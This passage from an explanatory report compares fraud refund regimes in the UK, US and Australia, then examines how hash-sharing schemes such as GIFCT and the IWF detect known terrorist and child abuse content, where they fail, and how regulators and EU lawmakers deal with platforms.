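Signatories refunded 68% of losses overall. The four large groups outside the code refunded 48%, or 17% excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee and refunded a larger share than any signatory. The Lending Standards Board, which oversaw the code, could fairly tell Open Banking Expo that signatories performed better than non-signatories. But the code was supposed to settle how signatories handled refunds, and the refund rates of the best and worst signatories still differed by 41 percentage points.

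Some of that gap may reflect different kinds of fraud, since banks' customers differ, but banks also treated similar claims very differently. The PSR (2023) found that some refunded victims automatically, others made them bear part of the loss, and some considered claims only in very narrow circumstances. Metro Bank refunded at least part of the loss in 84% of cases but returned only 46% of the money, so its customers were less likely to recover large losses in full.

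The last column of the table shows that banks that refunded less did not always have more fraud. AIB and Danske refunded the least and also had the lowest losses relative to the amount their customers sent. TSB refunded its own customers the most, but the accounts it gave fraudsters received more scam money per £1 million than those at any other large bank among the top 20 recipients.

### What publishing names achieved

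The published data showed which members refunded little and where the stolen money went, which a list of signatories could not show. Smaller firms, which did not have to send the PSR data on their performance, received 38% of scam losses by value but only 17% of consumer payments. The PSR worked this out from the records of the 14 largest groups, so a firm could not keep its name out of the published data by refusing to cooperate.

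One of the firms it exposed was Dzing Finance, which had received the most scam payments per million transactions in 2022. After the first report, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates such firms, stopped Dzing's payments activity while the firm fixed its controls. By the next report, Dzing was no longer among the 20 worst. The regulator might have acted anyway, but nobody could have compared firms' scam rates by looking at who had signed the code.

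Results that name firms can also be wrong. Skrill, a digital wallet company with the highest rate of incoming scam money in 2023, contested every case that the large banks had attributed to it, saying the payments were between customers' own accounts. The PSR had seen no evidence that this was always true, and Skrill had not challenged the data with the banks that supplied it.

Publishing the figures seems to have changed banks' behaviour much less. Most firms told Frontier Economics that they used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, but few brought up the figures without prompting. Frontier found no clear sign that customers left the banks that did badly. Nine of the 14 groups did refund a larger share in 2023 than in 2022, but the first results to name banks appeared only in October 2023, when banks already knew that compulsory refunds were coming.

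Under the voluntary system, banks refunded 60% of losses in the last data from before the compulsory scheme, down from 67% in 2023, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026). Metro Bank and the Co-operative Bank had left the code in March 2024. The emissions ratings that Sharkey and Bromley studied seem to have put more pressure on companies than these bank rankings did.

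### Compulsory refunds

The new scheme began on 7 October 2024. It covers every firm that offers consumer accounts using Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, including small firms that connect through a larger bank. The Bank of England set similar rules for CHAPS, which handles large transfers. The scheme protects individuals, very small businesses and charities.

The sending bank must normally refund the victim, less any deduction, within five business days, and the receiving bank bears half the cost. Banks need not refund more than £85,000 per claim, but more than 99% of eligible claims fall within that limit.

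The scheme has several exceptions:

- A bank may deduct up to £100 from each claim.
- It may refuse a customer who was not careful enough, for example by ignoring a relevant warning. Neither this exception nor the £100 deduction applies if a customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.
- The scheme excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, disputes about the quality of goods, and most transfers between a person's own accounts.

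These exclusions explain why two published refund rates differ so much. The PSR (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of their losses, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. That figure covers only the 301,500 claims, out of 438,300, that fell within the scheme's scope. Frontier also counted most of the claims outside it, and put refunds at 65% of losses, up from 54% before the scheme.

Refunds also remain uneven. Frontier estimates that they ranged from 48% to 94% of losses at former signatories and TSB, and from 21% to 45% at other firms. Differences in record-keeping and types of fraud explain part of this variation, but firms also use their discretion differently. One rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had been careless, while others never used that exception.

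### Did fraud fall, or did only refunds rise?

Fraud covered by the evaluation fell in the scheme's first year, when monthly losses over Faster Payments were about 21% lower than in 2023, a saving of £73 million a year. Banks refunded a larger share of the losses, but the total they refunded hardly changed because the losses were smaller.

Frontier dated each fraud by when it happened and counted only those that victims reported within six months. The six-month limit kept recent months from looking better merely because some victims had not yet reported the fraud, but it also left out many investment scams, which by one estimate take 18 months on average to come to light. The trade body UK Finance reported a rise in claims in 2025, but it counts claims when banks close them, so its figure includes older frauds.

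It is harder to say how much of the fall the scheme caused, because it applied to every firm at once, leaving no comparison group. Frontier bases its case for the scheme's effect partly on which firms improved most. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23%. Firms also said in interviews that the new liability had made them invest, especially in checks on incoming payments. One described a review led by its chief executive, which introduced new detection models and a system for holding risky payments.

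That pattern fits the incentive, but the worst performers also had the most room to improve, and unusually bad results often move back towards the average without any new policy. By the same month, the regulator had also extended recipient name checks to nearly all consumer payments, although the largest banks had used them for years. Frontier thinks fraud would have grown without the scheme, which would make 21% an underestimate of its effect, but losses at the 14 largest groups had already fallen by 12% between 2022 and 2023. The scheme probably caused a good part of the fall, but nobody has measured how much.

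Some criminals may have switched to payments outside the scheme. Losses on international transfers, which it does not cover, had been stable for several years but rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the scheme caused all of that increase, the extra losses cancel more than half of the £73 million saving. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, but they had been growing since before the scheme, and Frontier's main figure already includes many of them.

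Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so the measured saving exceeds the cost by £17 million to £29 million. Frontier's more cautious calculation adds an estimate for scams that are slow to surface and attributes all the growth in international fraud to the scheme. It gives a result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Neither calculation includes a value for the distress that victims avoided.

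More recent refund figures are ambiguous. Banks paid victims £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most since the scheme began, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). They closed 6% fewer eligible claims than in the third quarter of 2025, so the average refund must have grown. This could be due to large investment scams that took a long time to emerge or to a rise in expensive frauds.

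### Zelle's rules

Seven large US banks own Early Warning Services (EWS), the company that runs Zelle. US law requires banks to refund payments that a customer did not authorise, such as those made by a hacker. Courts have held that the law does not cover payments a criminal tricked the customer into making, so those refunds depend largely on Zelle's own rules.

EWS began requiring refunds for some of these scams in June 2023. Its chief executive, Cameron Fowler, told senators that the rule covered "qualifying" cases in which a criminal posed as a government agency, bank or service provider (*Statement of Cameron Fowler*, 2024). In the rule's first six months, victims got back $18.3 million, about 15–20% of the scam losses they disputed, according to *A Fast and Easy Way to Lose Money* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

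The earlier record was much worse. In 2020 JPMorgan Chase refunded three of 41,390 disputed scam payments, and Wells Fargo refunded none of 25,061. It is hard to believe that almost none of these disputes were genuine.

EWS also polices fraud rates at the banks that use Zelle, including its owners. Over 26 months, six of the seven owners broke its rules at least once because their rates of fraud and scams were too high. The Senate staff mention two resulting fees, $25,000 for Wells Fargo and $30,000 for Bank of America. By comparison, an acquirer paying Visa's charge of $8 per disputed or fraudulent payment would owe $30,000 after only 3,750 such payments. Such small fees gave the banks little reason to change, and EWS would have had to impose larger ones on the banks that own it.

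### The lawsuits and the banks' defence

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued EWS, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo on 20 December 2024. Fortune's *JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo sued over Zelle scams* (2024) reported alleged losses of $870 million. Under the Trump administration, the agency dropped the case in March 2025 and gave up the right to bring it again, according to the CFPB's case page, *Early Warning Services, LLC; Bank of America, N.A.; JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A.*

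New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued EWS, but not the banks, that August. Insurance Journal's *New York AG Sues Zelle, Claims Lax Security Led to $1 Billion* (2025) reported her allegations that fraudsters stole more than $1 billion and that Zelle waited until 2023 to adopt basic safeguards it had proposed four years earlier. EWS told Payments Dive that her account of those years is wrong.

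In July 2026 a New York judge let most of the case proceed. The judge had to assume James's allegations were true and made no finding that EWS broke the law, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026) explains. The parties can now demand evidence from each other, although Zelle told Stempel of Reuters that it would appeal.

Zelle argues that scams start elsewhere, on social media or by phone, and that its own rules already go further than the law. It also points out that more than 99.9% of payments bring no report of fraud or scams. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because even Metro Bank, which had the highest rate of scam payments sent among large UK banks in 2023, exceeded that percentage. Its rate was 137 per million, so more than 99.98% of its payments were free of reported scams. Britain still made refunds compulsory,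 because a tiny share of a huge number of payments can ruin many people.

The banks also object to the cost. Bank of America told PYMNTS that the federal case would impose "huge new costs" on the 2,200 banks and credit unions that offer Zelle. Zelle argues that guaranteed refunds would attract more scams. The best test of this so far is in Britain, where banks rejected only 0.5% of claims by value on the grounds that the customer had invented the fraud, and Frontier found no evidence that people had become less careful. A few firms suspect more false claims than they can prove, and only 24% of consumers knew about the refund scheme in January 2025, so these results could change as more people learn of it.

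### Australia's scams law

Australian banks tried an industry agreement first. Their Scam-Safe Accord of November 2023 promised name checks on payments, stronger identity checks for new accounts and more intelligence sharing, but no general right to a refund. In February 2025 Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act, which allows the government to impose duties on whole industries, starting with banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms. These companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and can face fines of more than A$50 million. The law reaches companies that the British refund scheme leaves out, including some of the online platforms where 69% of British scam cases start. But Australian victims get no automatic refund. To win compensation, they must show that a company failed in its duties, and the company holds most of the evidence.

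## How does hash-sharing detect known content, and what does it miss?

Hash-sharing finds copies of files that somebody has already checked and listed. It misses files that nobody has listed and copies that differ too much from the listed version. The main schemes publish how many hashes they hold and how many companies use them, but neither number measures what share of copies goes undetected.

### From a confirmed file to a match

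For terrorist content, GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes a process with five steps:

1. A platform identifies an image, video or document as terrorist material.
2. Software computes its hash.
3. If the item meets the scheme's inclusion rules, the platform adds the hash to the shared database, without any data about the user.
4. When someone uploads a file to another platform, that platform computes the file's hash and compares it with the database.
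5. If the hashes match, the second platform reviews the upload and decides under its own policies what to do.

Reconstructing a file from its hash is extremely difficult, according to GIFCT's report for 2024. Adding a hash does not remove anything from another platform.

A hash can match only the same picture or video, not a new one with a similar subject, so every copy of a new video gets past the database until someone has completed the first three steps. DNA screening is less limited, because its software can flag a sequence that nobody has ordered before if it resembles part of a known pathogen.

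### Exact and perceptual hashes

Members can contribute two kinds of hash to GIFCT's database. One kind, the exact (cryptographic) hash, matches only identical files, so it almost never produces a false match but misses any altered copy.

Perceptual hashes describe roughly what an image or video looks like. GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* explains that similar content produces hashes that are mathematically close. The platform chooses how close two hashes must be to count as a match. Perceptual hashes usually take more computing power to produce, store and use.

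A looser matching setting finds more copies but also produces more false matches. Suppose users upload 100 million images in a day, and 1,000 of them are copies of listed images. With a strict setting, the software finds 800 of the copies and wrongly matches one harmless image in a million, so reviewers get about 900 matches, of which 100 are wrong. With a looser setting, it finds 950 copies but wrongly matches one harmless image in 50,000, so reviewers get about 2,950 matches, of which 2,000 are wrong. In this invented example, the looser setting finds 150 more copies but makes 1,900 more false matches, because harmless uploads vastly outnumber prohibited ones.

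A platform can use both kinds of hash, for example by acting on exact matches at once and sending perceptual ones to a reviewer. Even a correct match shows only that two files look alike, and a news report may contain the same footage as a piece of propaganda.

### Lists of child sexual abuse material

Tech Coalition members use Microsoft's PhotoDNA more than any other tool to recognise known abuse images. According to the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*, 37 of the 57 members that answered its survey use it. PhotoDNA computes and compares hashes, so a platform also needs a list of known hashes to compare them with.

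One of the main hash lists belongs to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body to which platforms report child sexual abuse material. Platforms help build the list; Google's *Transparency Report*, for example, counts the hashes of newly found material that Google has contributed.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a non-profit, keeps another hash list. It added 317,101 new images and videos to it in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Its staff assessed 451,210 reports that year and confirmed that 311,610 of them contained or led to abuse material. They did not confirm the other 31%, which suggests how many wrong entries a list might collect if nobody checked reports first.

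Video is harder to match because companies use several kinds of hash, and software can't convert one into another. A platform with working software and access to a list can still miss a listed video if the list holds its hash in a different format. NCMEC, Meta, Google and Thorn, which makes detection tools, worked with the Tech Coalition on a system that makes the formats compatible with NCMEC's database. The system had hashed more than 784,000 videos by the end of 2025, including 435,000 that year.

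To detect new material, platforms increasingly use classifiers, machine-learning models that estimate whether an image or video shows abuse. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of Tech Coalition members using them rose from 13 to 41 for images and from 4 to 32 for video. Unlike a hash match, a classifier's result does not point to material a person has already confirmed as abuse. Platforms may need to rely on classifiers more as AI generates abuse images that no hash list contains.

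A platform may be able to use the account details in Lantern's signals to find an offender even if every file is new. In one case, Block closed 18 payment accounts after a warning from Meta, and Microsoft used the signals to act against several Xbox accounts. Law enforcement later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to an investigation that led to multiple arrests.

Six organisations then tested Lantern for financial crime. They shared 1,935 signals, which supported 108 investigations, and the Tech Coalition has since opened the programme to eligible financial institutions. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* warns that many industries now joining such exchanges lack the human rights experience that technology companies have built up. A mistake could also do more harm in finance, since losing a bank account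 is usually worse than having a post removed.

### GIFCT's list of terrorist content

Databases of terrorist content are fairly small, while those for child abuse material often contain millions of hashes, according to Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative that advises platforms. Terrorist material can be difficult to judge because context often determines whether it breaks a law or a platform's rules.

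GIFCT's founders initially limited the database to images and videos from groups on a UN sanctions list that covers al-Qaeda and Islamic State. GIFCT later added footage filmed by attackers, and then attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda. GIFCT (2021) had cited manifestos as an example of harmful content the database needed to cover.

GIFCT acknowledges that counterterrorism as a whole is biased towards focusing on Islamist extremism, and says that wider rules help correct this. In 2022, 97% of the hashes with an ideology label were for Islamist extremism. But only 0.05% of the database had such a label, so that figure is weak evidence about the rest.

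The table shows how the database has changed, using the three GIFCT reports for those years.

| | October 2022 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 2.1 million | 2.3 million | 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | 370,000 | 408,000 | 408,000 |
| Distinct images | 280,000 | 330,000 | 329,000 |
| Distinct videos | 90,000 | 78,000 | 79,000 |

A distinct item is a cluster of files that look the same, or nearly the same, to the human eye. One item can therefore have many hashes, about six on average.

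### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live. No hash list contained the video, because it was new. GIFCT's rules were still limited to groups on the UN list, so platforms that found the footage had no agreed place for its hash.

People also uploaded many versions. Members shared about 800 visually distinct items from the attack, according to GIFCT (2022). Someone had to find and confirm each version that perceptual matching didn't connect to one already listed.

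GIFCT created a separate label for the attack and extended its rules to attackers' own footage. Its members also set up a central channel for warning one another about attacks, and a procedure called the Content Incident Protocol. When GIFCT activated the protocol, members could share hashes of the footage while the event was unfolding. To qualify, a video had to show murder or attempted murder and be on a member's platform or certain to get there. The attacker or an accomplice also had to have made it, which excluded footage from bystanders.

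GIFCT first activated the protocol in October 2019, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. In May 2022 a gunman streamed an attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and members shared 870 distinct items, slightly more than after Christchurch. The protocol clearly did not stop people from making new versions. We can't tell from the number whether the protocol limited their spread, because members also find more versions when they look harder.

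Recent activation counts are also hard to compare. GIFCT reported seven activations in 2024 and 14 in 2025, but in September 2025 it replaced its levels of response with broader ones that also cover attackers with a large online presence who did not film the attack, and events about which little is clear. It classed eight of the 14 activations in 2025 under the new system, and six of those were advisories that did not open the database to new footage. Activations that did open the database fell from four in 2024 to two in 2025. The 2024 total is itself uncertain, because the later report lists only five activations for that year, leaving out Mumbai and Aleppo.

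### What a count of hashes or matches can prove

The number of hashes in a database is a poor measure of how much material it covers. Attackers in Udaipur, India, released a video of a killing in June 2022, and GIFCT members shared 54 distinct items while its response was active. By the end of 2025, the database held 119,764 hashes for Udaipur, compared with 46,280 for Buffalo, which had 870 items. Members may have added more items later, but the difference probably depends more on how they produce hashes than on how much footage existed.

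The database also grew by about 123,500 hashes in 2025, while the number of distinct items stayed at about 408,000. The new hashes may mostly be for more copies of known items, or members may have removed about as many items as they added. A smaller database can match content more precisely, as happened when members removed unreliable entries before the 2022 report.

A count of matches is closer to what matters, but it leaves out the misses, as a count of blocked DNA orders does. It can also rise just because the hash list grew or the platform loosened its matching setting. A platform could find a minimum number of misses by checking old uploads against newer hashes.

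The Tech Coalition's survey counts companies instead. The table gives its main results for hashing in 2025.

| Tool or list | Members using it, out of 57 |
|---|---|
| PhotoDNA for images | 37 |
| Thorn's Safer Hash for images | 21 |
| Own system for images | 17 |
| Thorn's Safer Hash for video | 15 |
| Google's CSAI Match for video | 12 |
| PhotoDNA for video | 10 |
| No video hashing | 13 |
| IWF list | 22 |
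| Thorn's list | 18 |

The 13 members without video hashing make up 23% of those that answered the survey. In 2024, 17 members were without it, but the two surveys cover different groups because 13 companies joined the coalition during 2025. Some members without video hashing may not need it, since the coalition includes the chipmaker Nvidia and the payments company Block.

More members use PhotoDNA than check the IWF's list, so some companies that use PhotoDNA may not detect an image the IWF adds unless it is also on another list they use. The survey doesn't show whether a company checks all its uploads or only those in one product.

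These answers are self-attested, as are the "mileposts", or steps towards better child safety, that members report to the Tech Coalition. Members reported 317 mileposts in 2025, up from 122 in 2024. Companies assess their own progress, as in Responsible Care, so the rise is not evidence that platforms missed less abuse.

BSR, a non-profit that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that publishing details of how the programme works could help offenders manipulate it. Openness might also expose companies to legal scrutiny and discourage them from taking part. BSR suggested showing some information only to a selected group. An outside tester could join that group and publish only the catch rate.

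### How one wrong entry spreads

A mistaken entry on a list can affect everyone who posts the same picture, while a mistaken decision about one post normally affects only one user. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined such an entry in a case from Colombia.

According to Oversight Board documents, Meta removed a cartoon from Facebook in January 2022 because it matched a picture in an internal bank of prohibited content. The cartoon, which a user had posted 16 months earlier, criticised police violence. It broke no rule, and Meta had been wrong to add it to the bank.

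The entry led to what the board called a mass removal of the image. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta corrected only individual posts and left the cartoon in the bank until the board took up the case. The removals probably affected many more than 215 people, because many users never appeal.

Meta said in its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that it had begun testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find the cause of false matches. The Oversight Board also wanted a limit on how long Meta could take to remove a bad entry after identifying it for review.

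The cartoon was in one company's own bank. On a shared list, a similar mistake could reach many companies, although GIFCT's members are supposed to judge each match for themselves. A member that disagrees with an entry can leave feedback visible to the others, but the company that added the entry normally decides whether to remove it, as with Mastercard's list of terminated merchants.

In 2022, 1.63% of the hashes in the database had feedback from a second member. For 6% of those, members said that the item did not meet the inclusion rules. These disputed hashes made up about 0.1% of the whole database, according to GIFCT, but the share that was wrongly included is unknown because no second member had commented on the other 98%. GIFCT also warns against applying the 6% to the whole database, because members did not choose at random which hashes to comment on.

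In 2022, GIFCT asked several members to check random samples of their own hashes. The members reported no significant errors, but found a very small number of wrong labels and even fewer items that did not belong, though GIFCT did not give the numbers. In a separate case, feedback led a member to remove two hashes of a music video that was not violent, graphic or explicit.

GIFCT could not repeat these checks because it does not hold the original files. Members delete their copies after a time to comply with privacy law, while the hashes generally stay in the database. If nobody notices an error early, it may therefore become impossible to confirm. Some members have removed hashes whose originals they no longer had, which avoids wrong matches but may also let known terrorist material through.

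The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a US research centre, led the broadest review of the inclusion rules. Its 2024 working group included GIFCT's members and experts from six government and civil society organisations. GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups* describes a plan for about five meetings between April and October to look for gaps in the rules and suggest what else the database should cover.

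START brought in outside expertise, but GIFCT convened the group and worked with START on the recommendations. GIFCT also had no original files to give the researchers, so they could review the rules more easily than check whether entries followed them. The recommendations aimed to make the database more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT (2025) promised to carry them out during 2025. At the end of that year, about 2% of hashes had feedback, the same as a year earlier.

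## Who deals with platforms that do not join, or join and do not act?

On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and broadcast the attack on Twitch, a livestreaming site. The broadcast lasted 24 minutes, according to The Root's account of a report that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published that October. For most of that time the gunman was driving to the supermarket. Twitch cut the stream about two minutes after he first shot someone. No more than 28 people saw any of it live.

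One of those viewers shared a saved copy, and a version soon appeared on Streamable, a small video host. People watched it there more than 3 million times before Streamable removed it the next afternoon, a Sunday, according to Stars and Stripes' *Only 22 saw the Buffalo shooting live. Millions have seen it since* (2022). Reporters had emailed the company early that morning and received an automatic reply saying its staff worked only Monday to Friday.

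Streamable did not belong to GIFCT at the time, so it could not use the shared hashes. Facebook did belong, and would probably have blocked uploads of the video itself. But a hash of a video does not match a link to it, and one link to the Streamable copy stayed on Facebook for more than ten hours and was shared 46,000 times. GIFCT had announced in 2021 that it would also share the web addresses of terrorist content, but *Incident Response* (2022), its review of the attack, acknowledged that this was not yet in place. With shared addresses, members could have stopped sending viewers to Streamable whether or not Streamable cooperated.

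Members let copies through as well. Days after the attack, an analyst at ISD, a research group that studies extremism, found that the most viewed copies were on Twitter, one of GIFCT's founders. One had almost 460,000 views, according to ISD's *Videos of the Buffalo mass shooting remain online* (2022). The civil rights group SPLC later looked for footage of three livestreamed attacks, including Buffalo and Christchurch, and found that most copies of each were posted to Twitter. Although the largest known leak was at a non-member, getting every host to join would not have been enough to stop the copies.

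In *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), the UK communications regulator Ofcom reached a similar conclusion. It credited GIFCT and schemes like it with reducing the spread of such footage since Christchurch, but thought no single scheme could solve the problem without smaller and newer services.

### What the schemes offer to outsiders

GIFCT cannot make a company join, and it does not accept every company that applies. An applicant needs:

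- public rules against terrorist content
- a way to handle users' reports and appeals
- regular transparency reports
- a public commitment to human rights
- a willingness to explore new technical tools and to support civil society groups that challenge extremism.

These conditions exclude companies that want the label but intend to do nothing to earn it. They also exclude well-meaning companies with few staff, such as hosts with nobody on duty at weekends, which probably need the hashes more than most.

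GIFCT therefore coaches applicants. Tech Against Terrorism and BSR used to help, but GIFCT planned to do all the coaching itself from 2025. Of the companies working towards membership in 2024, four published their first transparency reports and two improved their rules on terrorist content. Six companies joined that year, including Streamable, bringing the total to 33 members. GIFCT's advisory committee also wants to attract platforms "at higher risk and with less interest in regulation", but coaching only works with companies that want to join.

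None of the conditions requires a member to check uploads against the database. At the end of 2024, GIFCT listed 24 services that had connected to the database or were connecting. Some of the other members, such as a travel marketplace, may have little use for it.

To make checking easier, the IWF began testing a free service called Image Intercept in July 2025. It lets start-ups and other growing companies compare uploads with the IWF's list, and it accepts several kinds of hash, so small companies do not have to deal with incompatible formats themselves. By the end of the year the service had checked more than 12.5 million images and videos and found over 16,000 matches, according to the IWF's *How We Work With Companies*. That is about one in 780. The companies that volunteered for the test may not be typical, but the result is good evidence that known abuse material reaches small platforms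 too.

Some sites will never want such a service, and the IWF tries to reach them through companies they depend on. The operator of the .org domain pays for a programme that gives other domain registries free alerts about abuse material on sites they register. The IWF also gave the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase almost 2,000 payment addresses, and Coinbase closed more than 1,100 accounts. Registries and exchanges mostly help the IWF by choice, whereas a card network can hold an acquirer to its contract.

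### Why Telegram changed its mind

Telegram was large enough not to need help. The BBC's *Telegram U-turns and joins child safety scheme* reports that it had more than 950 million monthly users and had repeatedly refused to work with the IWF or any similar scheme. In August 2024 the IWF, NCMEC and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told NBC News that Telegram had largely ignored them. IWF's *Telegram ignored outreach from child safety watchdogs before CEO's arrest, groups say* (2024) reproduces that report.

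French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in Paris that month over the app's alleged failure to moderate extreme content. On 4 December Telegram joined the IWF. It agreed to use the IWF's data alongside its own tools, but only in the public parts of the app (IWF, 2024).

The arrest of Telegram's founder is the most likely reason it agreed. Child protection groups had asked for years without success, and Telegram agreed within four months of the arrest. Other pressures may have contributed, and their effects can't be separated from a single case. Still, the order of events fits King and Lenox's argument that outsiders with real power should impose the sanctions, since the IWF had nothing to threaten Telegram with.

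Prosecutors can't easily arrest the founder of every company that doesn't join. The founder has to travel to a country willing to make the arrest, and the threat of arrest could frighten other platforms into removing lawful material. Governments could also use that threat against an app just because it hosts their critics.

### Members that lapse

Twitter, now called X, has partly withdrawn from GIFCT. It was one of the four founders, but by the end of 2024 only the other three, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, were on the board that runs the scheme. X was still listed among the services connected or connecting to the hash database, so it apparently kept access to the scheme's main benefit.

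Twitter's checks had also failed for a time. Between March and May 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, used software to compare images in about 100,000 public tweets with PhotoDNA's list of known abuse material. It found more than 40 matches. Twitter should have caught these images when people posted them, and it appeared to fix the fault after the researchers reported it.

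The researchers could not calculate a miss rate from the 40 matches because they could not know how many images Twitter had blocked. But the matches prove that a company can have the right tool and a list to use with it and still let known images through. The researchers found the fault only because they could collect tweets in bulk, and Twitter was then making that access far more expensive. A company that controls the data can end an outside test without refusing it, by raising the price of access.

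Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can legally require companies to explain what they do about child sexual abuse material, and it publishes much of what they say. In its first report, in December 2022, two of the largest technology companies admitted that they did not check files stored in their cloud services for known abuse images. In August 2025, the regulator reported that large companies were still not using hash matching on every part of their services.

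That is more detail than the Tech Coalition's survey gives. The regulator can also fine companies that don't answer its questions properly, as it did in 2023 when it fined X A$610,500. But it still relies on what companies report, and a company that truthfully says it uses hash matching may not know that its system has stopped working, as Twitter's had.

### What a low number of reports means

US law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC when they find it, but does not require them to look for it. More than 1,600 companies had registered to send reports by 2023, but only 245 of them sent any that year. Five services sent about 90% of the 36.2 million reports.

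Some of the other companies have little to find. A company that hosts few pictures or has few users may go a whole year without coming across anything it has to report, so a lack of reports doesn't necessarily mean it isn't trying.

Encryption is another reason. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company can't compare the files in it with a hash list. NCMEC's total fell to 20.5 million reports in 2024. Part of the fall came from a new option to combine related reports, but the number of separate incidents also fell, by 7 million to 29.2 million. Nothing suggests that people were sharing less abuse material. Meta started to encrypt Messenger by default in December 2023, which probably explains some of the drop.

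The last explanation is lack of effort. In 2023 Apple sent 267 reports, while Google sent about 1.47 million. Encryption alone can't explain why Apple's count is so low. WhatsApp also encrypts its messages, but it sent about 1.4 million reports because it can still check unencrypted material such as profile pictures and act on users' complaints. To tell these explanations apart, a regulator has to know how much material a company can see and which parts it checks. The Australian regulator asks companies for something close to this.

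### The British requirement

The UK's Online Safety Act allows Ofcom to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for failing to meet its legal duties. Under a code of practice that took effect in March 2025, Ofcom expects hash matching from large services with a medium or high risk of hosting child sexual abuse images, and from high-risk file-sharing services of any size. This does not apply to private messages. A company may use another method if it can show that it still meets its duties.

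These duties depend on what a service does and whether people in the UK use it, so a company cannot avoid them by staying out of the IWF or GIFCT. The act also covers terrorist material. After the Buffalo attack, Ofcom said the bill would require services to assess the risk of hosting such material and take it down swiftly once they knew about it, which would be difficult for a host that does not read its email at weekends.

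A regulator still has to find the company. When reporters visited the Delaware address that Streamable gave as its base, they found locked doors and a "For Sale" sign, and a second address was a mailing address for hundreds of companies. Streamable had a known owner in London, so Ofcom could probably have reached it. Small hosts with no such owner would be harder to fine, and a regulator might have to rely on domain registries or payment companies, as the IWF does.

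### The EU's temporary permission

In the EU, privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages, so a company needs an exemption before it can scan them. A temporary exemption from 2021 allowed messaging services to look for child sexual abuse material if they chose to. In March 2026 the European Parliament wanted to extend it only until August 2027 and narrow what it covered. Talks with the national governments failed, and on 26 March the Parliament rejected the proposed extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exemption expired on 3 April.

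apd.cat's *100% of providers lose legal protection to scan messages* (2026) reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue their voluntary measures, although they no longer had clear legal cover. This makes the highest estimate of reports missed because of the lapse hard to believe. The EPP Group, the Parliament's main centre-right group, put it at up to 55,000 a day in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*. That would be 20 million a year for the EU, about as many as NCMEC received from the whole world in 2024. Some scanning probably did stop, but the figure seems to assume that all of it stopped, including outside Europe.

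The exemption came back in July through an unusual vote, in which the text would pass unless 360 members, a majority of all the seats, voted to reject it. Only 314 did, while 276 voted against rejection, so the text passed even though most of those who voted wanted to reject it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) that more than 100 members were absent from this last session before the summer break. Members did exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from the exemption, which applies from 31 July 2026 until 3 April 2028.

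In other votes that day, 345 members supported a proposal to forbid searches for abuse material that nobody had yet identified, and 322 supported one to limit scanning to specific suspects. Both proposals had more votes for than against but fell short of the 360 needed. Comparing files with a list of known images therefore seems to have somewhat more support than using classifiers to find new ones, though not a majority when it covers everyone's messages.

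Negotiators were still working on a permanent law in early December. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the national governments and the European Commission want to make the voluntary system permanent, while the Parliament prefers compulsory orders aimed at suspects. A permanent voluntary system would still cover only the companies that volunteer, and Reuter lists five that currently do: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo. Companies could not opt out under the Parliament's plan, but they would search the messages of far fewer people.

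Encryption could also be disputed again. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) explains that negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the law. But after a leak, the German Bar Association warned that Ireland, which was chairing the governments' side, wanted to remove the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. Removing it could allow companies to check files on a user's own device before encrypting them. The next round of talks was due on 8 December.

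### Privacy, free expression and the replies

The German lawyers object mainly that scanning treats everyone as a suspect. Their president, Stefan von Raumer, told Reuter that mass surveillance does not become lawful just because companies carry it out voluntarily. He would allow searches of private messages only for known abuse material, and only when a judge has ordered them against a particular suspect. He also wants the law to protect confidential communication between lawyers and clients. Breyer (2026), a long-standing campaigner against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning. EDRi's *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* adds that few safeguards limit what else companies do with the messages they scan.

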